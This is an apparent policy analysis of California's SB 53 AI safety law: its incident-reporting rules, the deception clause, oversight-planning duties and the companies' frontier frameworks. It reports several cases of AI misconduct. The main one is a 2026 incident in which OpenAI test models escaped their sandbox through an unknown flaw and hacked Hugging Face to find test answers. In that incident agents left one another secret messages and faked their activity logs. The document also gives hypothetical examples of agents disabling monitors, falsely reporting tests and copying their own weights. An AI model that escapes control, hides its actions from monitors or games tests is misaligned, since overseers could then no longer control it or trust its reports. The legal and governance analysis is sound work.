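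Financial loss does not count as harm from loss of control, however large it is. If an agent locked out its operators and moved $900 million out of customers' accounts, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the deception clause applied, because the theft would injure nobody and fall below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

The meaning of "loss of control" here is also unclear. On a narrow reading, the term requires that people tried and failed to direct or stop the model, or at least that they could not have done so. But the committee's analyses describe loss-of-control scenarios as those where models do harm "without the direct control of a human overseer". That could include an agent that nobody was watching, even if people could have stopped it.

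### The conditions in the deception clause

The deception clause is the only entry that can apply before anyone is hurt. For it to apply, a model's behaviour must meet several conditions.

This clause applies only if the model uses "deceptive techniques", which the law does not define. Writing false entries in an activity log clearly counts. Openly refusing an order or switching off a monitoring program in plain view is not deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intended. The word "techniques" may help a little, because it draws attention to what the model did rather than its intent.

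The deception clause applies only when a model deceives its frontier developer. It does not cover a model that hides its actions from a bank using it but not from the company that trained it, or one that deceives someone who has downloaded its weights. The evasion clause in the definition of catastrophic risk is broader in this respect, since it also covers evading a user's control.

The deception must also be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. A coding agent that falsely reports having run a test, to finish sooner, has misled its developer but may not have subverted any control. If the test was a required safety check, the agent probably has subverted one. The phrase "to subvert" suggests that a failed attempt also counts.

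SB 53 exempts deception from the duty to report if it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exemption does not cover deception in other tests, such as a model faking its logs during a mathematics test. Without any exemption, the companies that looked hardest for deception would have had the most to report, which would have given them a reason to look less hard.

Finally, the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't specify what to compare the risk with, or how large an increase is material. A company might put the yearly chance of its model causing a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, then raise the estimate to 3 in 10,000 after finding that the model has been faking logs. The estimated risk has tripled, but it has risen by only 0.02 percentage points. The company could defend calling the increase material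 or immaterial, and it is the first to decide whether to report.

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. They also object that a developer may need more information to tell whether an event shows increased risk, and that reports are meant to produce that information.

### What the July 2025 version covered

SB 53 once defined a critical safety incident much more broadly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the 8 July 2025 version before its hearing that month.

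| Kind of incident | Version of 8 July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Same wording, with a revised definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | Causing death, bodily injury, or damage to "rights in money or property" | Causing death or bodily injury |
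| Deception | Any deception to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Models covered | Any foundation model of a large developer | Frontier models |

At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to also require developers to report the first time a model reached one of their own thresholds for a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk. This would have warned the state before any harm, but the requirement was gone from the bill by September.

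There was a good argument for narrowing the July text somewhat. Under that text, an agent ignoring its instructions and deleting a customer's $20 music file might have counted as a critical safety incident, as might an employee opening a file of model weights without permission. Deception could have produced even more reports. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

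If a developer's staff start 200,000 agent sessions a day and the agent hides something from its monitors in 1 session out of 10,000, there will be 20 incidents a day, and 300 by the time the first report is due. The state must review every report from a developer, so a serious warning could get lost among trivial ones.

The argument against narrowing is that most reports will now come after somebody has been injured or killed. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law covering only massive damage or loss of life gives the government little information it would not already have. The narrowing also fits poorly with SB 53's findings, which describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. The Working Group's report, which the bill was meant to implement, praised reporting systems in other industries for collecting "near misses".

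The concern about trivial reports is weakest for stolen weights, because outright theft of a frontier model is likely to be rare and always worth knowing about. A thief might not use the model to hurt anyone until months later, and investigators would then have to connect the injury to the theft. The legislature could have kept a duty to report theft while excluding minor breaches of access rules.

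For property damage, a minimum of $1 million, for example, would have excluded the music file and still covered the $900 million theft. Setting a minimum for deception is harder, because there may be no simple measure of how serious it is. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report less urgent events periodically and be allowed to combine and anonymise their reports. That would have suited a developer with 20 minor cases a day better than either a separate report on each one or no reports at all.

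### From discovery to the annual summary

A developer normally has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. The law does not define discovery, which matters most for deception because the facts may emerge slowly. In the following example, each date could reasonably start the clock:

| Date | What the developer learns | Report due if the clock starts here |
|---|---|---|
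| 1 March | An agent's activity log has unexplained gaps | 16 March |
| 10 March | The agent faked entries to hide that it had disabled its monitor | 25 March |
| 25 March | The behaviour shows a materially higher risk of a catastrophic cyberattack | 9 April |

The last date fits the wording best, because the behaviour is a critical safety incident only if it demonstrates increased risk. But this reading gives developers an incentive to delay the assessment. SB 1047's 72-hour period, by contrast, would have started once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

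The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. SB 53 partly deals with this by letting developers file an amended report when they learn more.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It must still report to Cal OES within the usual 15 days. The July committee added the 24-hour rule after comparing the bill with New York's RAISE Act, which then required reports within 72 hours. Staff also doubted that the Attorney General, who would have received the reports under the July text, could respond quickly to an emergency.

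Staff gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon, but that discovery may not trigger the 24-hour rule. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and help with a weapon counts as one only if harm results or the model also deceived its developer. The rule is more useful when an incident has injured someone and may injure others.

The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. Developers and members of the public can file through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers can also use the portal to submit summaries of risks from internal use. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

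Arnold and Llerena argue that such brief reports would leave out much of what officials need, including what instructions the model had, how hard its restrictions were to escape, and how long the developer took to notice. They propose giving agencies the power to demand more detail and to investigate.

Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Keeping companies anonymous may be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If only two companies report incidents in a year, even a vague description could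 reveal which company had which incident.

Developers may eventually be able to follow a federal reporting standard instead of SB 53's. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated standard complies with SB 53's reporting rules if it meets that standard and violates SB 53 if it does not. The federal standard need not require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving reports directly from these developers while keeping the power to enforce the duty.

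### Four cases

| Case | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| A model used inside the company hides that it has disabled its monitor | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| The same model does the same thing in a test designed to provoke it | No |
| A model copies itself to an outside server and injures nobody | Usually no |
| An unsupervised agent makes an error that kills one person | Unclear |

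In the internal case, whether the condition is met depends largely on what else the model can do. If the model can break into well-defended computer networks by itself, hiding from its monitors is strong evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The developer can reasonably decide that the condition is not met if the model can do little more than simple office tasks, such as formatting spreadsheets.

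The staged test is exempt even if its result is alarming. The exemption might not apply if the researchers found the deception by accident while testing something else, such as the model's ability to write code.

The model that copies itself has removed its weights without permission, and its developer may have lost control of the copy. The entries covering those two events don't apply, because both require death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report the escape under the deception clause if the model hid the transfer from its monitors and the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model didn't try to hide the transfer, the clause would not apply, even though the copy might be just as dangerous.

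An example of the fatal error is a hospital agent that misreads a patient's weight and orders ten times the correct dose overnight, with no nurse or doctor checking its orders. Under the narrow reading of "loss of control", this is a fatal mistake but not a reportable incident if staff could have cancelled the order at any moment. The committee's broader description would include it, because no human was directly in control. The narrow reading seems better, since the broad one would count almost any fatal error by an unattended agent as a loss of control. A cautious developer would still report the death. If staff had tried to cancel the order and the agent had kept reissuing it, the developer would clearly have to report the incident.

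### The Hugging Face breach

The public cannot tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Pho's article in Mission Local.

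She was speaking at a hearing on the OpenAI episode. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a closed environment with some of their usual safety filters switched off. The models' only route out was an internal service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

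Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

He was right about most of the definition. Many people would call the escape a loss of control, but nobody died or suffered a reported injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is harder to tell whether the deception clause applied.

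KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the law's wording supports them, because the exemption covers tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test without the usual safeguards invites models to get around controls, but the test was plainly not meant to include an attack on an outside company.

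In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported in late August that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs inside OpenAI's systems looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring.

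Arnold and Llerena thought the breach was too remote from mass casualties or enormous losses to easily meet the remaining condition, increased catastrophic risk. But large numbers of agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack on a real company without meaningful human oversight. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. Their conduct is substantial evidence that similar models could cause much greater damage, though it doesn't show how likely such damage is.

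On the evidence available by September, OpenAI had a reasonable argument that it did not have to report. Snow's answer does not settle the question, because it was too confident and he gave it before METR and Redwood published their findings. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not address the faked logs.

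The date of discovery could also matter. OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated the problem or fixed it. Their report therefore cannot show when OpenAI knew enough to start the 15-day reporting period.

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. An incident under that bill did not have to involve injury or deception, but it had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument.

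In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also concluded that California needed to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November, Bonta sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, CalMatters reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

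## SB 53's duty to plan for models that circumvent oversight

SB 53's planning duty begins much earlier than its reporting duty, which mostly begins after somebody has been hurt. According to AGORA's copy of the enacted text, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The duty covers models that nobody outside the company has used.

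The law does not define "oversight mechanisms", but the phrase should include monitoring software and human approval of a model's actions. Unlike the deception clause in the reporting rules, the duty also covers models that hide nothing, such as one that openly switches off its monitor.

The duty covers only catastrophic risk. For example, a developer need not plan for an agent that skips a code review unless the developer can foresee a material risk that the skipped review would contribute to a catastrophe.

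Two other required parts of the framework concern unreleased models. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". The law does not define "extensively", and a model copying its own weights probably would not count as a "party".

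### Why internal use matters

A company's staff may give a model more freedom than customers do so that it can write code, run experiments and help train other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had considered internal deployments and major training runs its riskiest work. Both can give an advanced model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

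Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, reaches a similar view of the company's own models. It judges that misalignment that the company knows about, or that appears only in certain contexts, is less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through internal use.

Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company gave to a limited group of its staff. The staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the day before it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

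Those models were being tested, which might not count as "internal use" under SB 53. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, so a developer could argue that testing belongs to development. Its framework would still have to cover the risk, because the general duties to set thresholds and apply safeguards include development. But the developer might leave the test out of its summaries to the state, because those cover only internal use.

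OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

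### What the state sees and the public does not

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. It doesn't have to publish one for a model it keeps inside the company, but it must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Suppose a company's engineers begin using a new model on 5 January and the company releases it on 20 July. If the company assesses the model promptly and reports at the end of each quarter, Cal OES could learn about a serious risk on 31 March, almost four months before the public might learn about it at release. If the company instead reported yearly and could defend that schedule as reasonable, Cal OES might learn about the risk no earlier than the public.

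SB 53 also refers to "any assessment" without expressly setting a minimum number of internal assessments, so how often a developer must make one depends largely on its own framework.

An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. Stanford Law School's (2025) outline of the July 2025 version, which was still current in late August, lists "Internal use assessment publication" where the enacted law has the summaries to Cal OES. The outline also lists a redaction procedure, so developers would have had some way to protect sensitive details.

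The enacted law exempts the summaries from California's Public Records Act, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Unlike with incident reports, the law does not expressly require Cal OES to review the summaries, authorise it to share them, or require it to publish anything about them.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because an honest assessment might explain which monitors a model can evade, and a thief or a hostile government could use that information. The legislature gave a similar reason in the law. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from noticing weak assessments, and SB 53 doesn't assign anyone at Cal OES to look for them. Publication with redactions, as in the August version, would have been a better compromise for assessments that do not reveal specific weaknesses.

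### Penalties for breaking a self-written plan

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The developer chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. If it fails to follow the framework, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, even if nobody was hurt. The same maximum applies to failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance.

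Under SB 53, a developer accused of making a false statement has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law provides no such defence for failing to follow a framework, so a developer that honestly misunderstood its own commitments could still be liable.

SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a company promised to monitor a model and then used it unmonitored for 90 days, a court might find one violation or 90, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $90 million. The lower figure would hardly trouble the largest companies. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $20 billion. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

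Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones. If a company promises to stop internal use within an hour after a model disables its monitor, it would break its framework by taking three hours, whereas a company that promises only "appropriate steps" might take three days and still have an arguable defence.

SB 53 does not forbid a developer from weakening a safeguard in its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a commitment shortly before a model would have triggered it.

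Gallagher argues that companies should not write the standards that bind them. Her article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. She points to accounting, where an expert body under a federal regulator sets the rules. She also cites an opposing view from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. Ball's argument is a good reason to keep technical tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let each company decide what happens when its model fails one.

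### What the companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares frameworks from about a dozen companies. Their common elements include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights, and conditions for halting a release. METR describes the usual safeguards on released models as ways to prevent "unauthorized use", a description that fits misuse better than a model acting on its own. The companies differ much more in how they handle loss of control than in these common elements.

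| Company and framework | Description of the risk | Threshold or test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | AI sabotage and loss of control | Tiers of capability | No binding safeguards attached to the tiers, according to Gallagher |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
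| Google DeepMind, version of September 2025 | Misaligned models interfering with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down | Levels of ability to accelerate AI research | Review of a safety case |
| Meta, version of February 2025 | No separate category | None | None |
| xAI, version of August 2025 | Dishonesty | Lying more than 50 percent of the time on a benchmark | No deployment |

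OpenAI published its framework for SB 53 on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after the law took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the European code's wording, about directing, modifying or shutting down a model, with SB 53's clauses on evading control and autonomous crime. Its tiers for loss of control work roughly as follows:

- **Tier 1:** the model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations with heavy prompting.
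- **Tier 2:** the model works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection by many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

These tiers combine general ability with stealth. A model that was superb at hacking and hiding but mediocre at most other work would not meet Tier 3 as written, though it might be very hard to stop. Tier 3 is also hard to test for, because a model that belongs there can defeat the monitoring. OpenAI partly answers this by noting that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

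No tier triggers a particular safeguard. OpenAI weighs the remaining risk as a whole and, if it is too high, does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce it enough. Its framework covers models deployed outside the company and, "in some cases", internal risks from models circumventing oversight. SB 53 has no such qualification, so OpenAI would have to defend any decision to leave a model out of the framework if its internal use posed a catastrophic risk.

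OpenAI also keeps an older document, the Preparedness Framework, in which it commits to more in places. OpenAI (2026) calls this document the foundation of the company's approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. At the older framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The top cybersecurity tier in the newer framework covers almost the same abilities, but there OpenAI commits only to withholding deployment if the risk is unacceptable.

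This difference soon mattered in practice. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. In August, it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. It was the first major company to publish a plan for SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic describes that plan as a tiered system covering loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. It calls its separate Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework".

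Anthropic's voluntary policy once had a clearer requirement on misalignment. If a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, the company had to describe the most immediate risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage.

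Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the earlier version. Gallagher reports that the new version dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

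SB 53's ban on materially false statements applies to anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in voluntary documents. A company could therefore be liable if its voluntary policy described a monitoring programme it did not have. But a company can break a voluntary promise without having lied, so the ban protects the public less than a duty to comply would.

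Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to control them. It also extended its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptably low, to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

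Google's framework also promises further evaluation when an update brings a "material increase in performance", so Google has to judge when a model has changed enough to be tested again. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Gallagher reports that Google at first relied on its evaluations of the older model and later said it had run more tests. SB 53 lets developers explain for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

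Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under SB 53, a large developer must also address its internal use of models and the risk that they evade control.

xAI set the most precise test. Its framework barred deployment of a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures dishonesty. According to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a similar release today could lead to a dispute about whether the framework really contained that exception.

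The xAI threshold is easy to check but reveals little about control, because a model could tell the truth in conversation and still copy itself to another server when an instruction seemed to require it. The threshold is also lenient, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 concerned safeguards against misalignment. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it was treating the model as "high" as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

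The rating mattered for loss of control because cybersecurity was the only category in OpenAI's framework that triggered safeguards against misalignment, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the version at issue. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that SB 53 had made the framework's commitments legally binding. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but maintained that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction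 with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore could not prove the model lacked this ability, and that an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said he did not find the wording ambiguous and that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release.

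The complaint had some merit. If a safeguard depends on an ability that a company cannot measure well, it is cautious to apply the safeguard when the result is uncertain, as OpenAI did with the cybersecurity rating itself. But a court would first have to decide what the framework required, and it might accept OpenAI's reading if the text supported it. The clarification in the safety report is weaker evidence for that reading, since OpenAI published it with the model whose release was in dispute.

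The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute came up again in July after the Hugging Face breach, and Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported no ruling on it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the models in the breach clearly had long-range autonomy because they had reportedly worked alone for days, and he asked where the safeguards were. His argument is stronger for those models than for GPT-5.3-Codex, because they are newer and may have abilities it lacked.

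By then OpenAI had named its newer Frontier Governance Framework as the one that satisfied SB 53, which makes it harder to argue that the law requires OpenAI to keep every promise in the older document. The Attorney General could still rely on the newer one, which describes model execution as "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in closed environments with limited routes out. OpenAI could reply that it did restrict the routes out and that the models found a flaw. Under SB 53, the courts would have to decide whether a failed safeguard breaks a promise to have one.

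### Federal action against state laws

Federal opposition to state AI laws does not appear to have changed these duties. Congress failed to impose a moratorium on such laws in 2025, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal safety-framework requirement to replace them. OpenAI still treated SB 53 as binding in the framework it published two months later, and Cal OES was applying the law in August.

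SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, so an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit could end the framework duties. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, if a defence agency's contract barred a developer from disclosing anything about a model it was building for the agency, the developer might not have to send Cal OES a summary of the risks from using that model internally.

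## Which clauses the opponents attacked

Opponents fought SB 1047's shutdown rules from beginning to end and objected to incident reporting in both 2024 and 2025. They also attacked SB 53's autonomous-crime clause, and legislators then made most of the changes they wanted. The clauses on autonomous crime and loss of control look like easy targets, because when the legislature debated the bills, no AI model was known to have committed a major crime by itself or escaped its developer's control outside a test. One account of the bills' history is that opponents surprisingly left these clauses alone. Their letters to legislators and the governor support this for SB 1047's autonomous-crime clause and, to a large extent, for SB 53's evasion clause.

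### Who wrote, and about what

The California Chamber of Commerce led the main opposition group, a coalition of business associations that included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CalChamber (2024) was publishing complaints about SB 1047 by early April. The coalition sent legislators the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) before the Assembly voted in August. After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto it.

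Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed both bills. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a letter about SB 1047 on 2 August. Anthropic (2024) told legislators in July that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. It wrote to Newsom in August, after they had made some of the changes it wanted (Anthropic 2024). The Business Software Alliance criticised SB 53 in 2025, while the bill still included independent audits.

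Committee staff printed only parts of some letters, which are marked "excerpts" in the table. A "no" for these letters is weak evidence, because the complaint might be in a part that staff left out.

| Letter | Main targets | Autonomous crime | Incident reporting | Shutdown (SB 1047) or evasion of control (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress, April 2024 (excerpts) | Speculative risks, certification, advantages for existing models | No | No | Mocks the idea of models "spun out of control" |
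| Chamber of Commerce coalition, spring 2024 | Certification before training, thresholds, liability, penalties | No | Yes, including autonomous behaviour | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | Enforcement before any harm, a new state agency | No; accepts the risk | Deadline only | Only the power to order a model's deletion |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2024 | Thresholds, perjury, liability, vagueness, open source | No | No | Yes |
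| California Chamber of Commerce, August 2024 | Liability, checks on cloud customers, vagueness | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Audits, injunctions | No | Deadline only | No |
| Chamber of Progress, July 2025 (excerpts) | Vague definitions, published detail | No | No | Yes |
| Chamber of Commerce coalition, July 2025 (excerpts) | Company size, overlapping definitions, published detail | Yes | Yes | No |
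| Business Software Alliance, 2025 (excerpts) | Regulation of a single technology, audits | Only the definition as a whole | Yes | Only the definition as a whole |
| Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, September 2025 (excerpts) | Company size, trade secrets, quarterly summaries, whistleblowing, penalties | No | Deadline only | No |

Meta, Google and OpenAI also criticised SB 1047 in their own letters, which the table does not cover. The table therefore shows clauses that opponents attacked, but they may have attacked others too.

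### Shutdown and incident reporting in 2024

In April 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) argued that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from publishing their models. The bill was amended to address this complaint, and by the end of August it required developers to be able to shut down only what they controlled. In September, CalChamber still listed "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" among its reasons for a veto.

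One of Andreessen Horowitz's three arguments against the requirement was that the text covered even models outside the developer's control. The August amendments removed this ambiguity.

The firm also argued that developers cannot know before training whether a model will be covered, so they would have to build a kill switch into every model. This argument is less convincing, because a company about to spend $100 million on computing would normally have a budget and a planned number of operations, and could leave a margin for error if it was close to the threshold.

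Its other argument was that criminals could exploit a kill switch, as they can exploit a backdoor in encryption. A shutdown control is one more thing to protect, but abusing it would mostly just interrupt a service rather than expose private messages, as an encryption backdoor can. When a company runs a model on its own servers, its staff can already turn the model off, so the requirement would have added little new danger.

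The coalition's complaint about incident reporting came closest to addressing models that act on their own. In the spring of 2024, the coalition quoted the entry on a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" and objected that the bill did not define "unsafe", so developers would have to guess what to report. Legislators had removed "unsafe" by June. The coalition also argued that nobody could report incidents in an open model without monitoring everyone who had downloaded it. It objected to the vagueness and the work involved, but did not dispute that models might behave this way.

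In July, Anthropic asked to extend the deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days. It argued from its own experience that a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the problem. SB 1047 kept the 72-hour deadline. SB 53 later adopted 15 days, though not necessarily because of Anthropic's request.

The requirement on models that build other models drew almost no comment. After legislators added it in April 2024, the coalition listed it among several changes that had not eased its concerns, but did not object to it specifically.

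### The near-silence about autonomous crime

None of the 2024 letters in the table expressly criticises SB 1047's autonomous-crime clause. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in its floor alert that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include "automated phishing campaigns", which use fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. A model that ran such a campaign with little supervision could fall under the autonomous-crime clause, so the Chamber may have had that clause in mind, but it could also have meant the definition's entry on cyberattacks.

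Either way, the complaint leaves out the $500 million damage threshold. A campaign that took an average of $2,000 from each victim would need 250,000 victims to reach it, a harm few people would call trivial.

Andreessen Horowitz made two arguments against SB 1047 that it could easily have extended to the autonomous-AI clause, but it did not extend either. It argued that the bill was unnecessary because existing law already punishes the harms the bill covers, and gave weapons of mass destruction, bioweapons and large cyberattacks as examples. It did not mention crimes by an unsupervised model, for which this argument is much weaker because there may be no guilty person to punish. The firm also criticized vague wording, but its examples were "artificial intelligence" and "reasonable assurance", not the clause's equally undefined test of how independently a model had acted.

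In the April 2024 committee record, the most specific criticism of the clause came from the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill but thought the $500 million threshold was too high.

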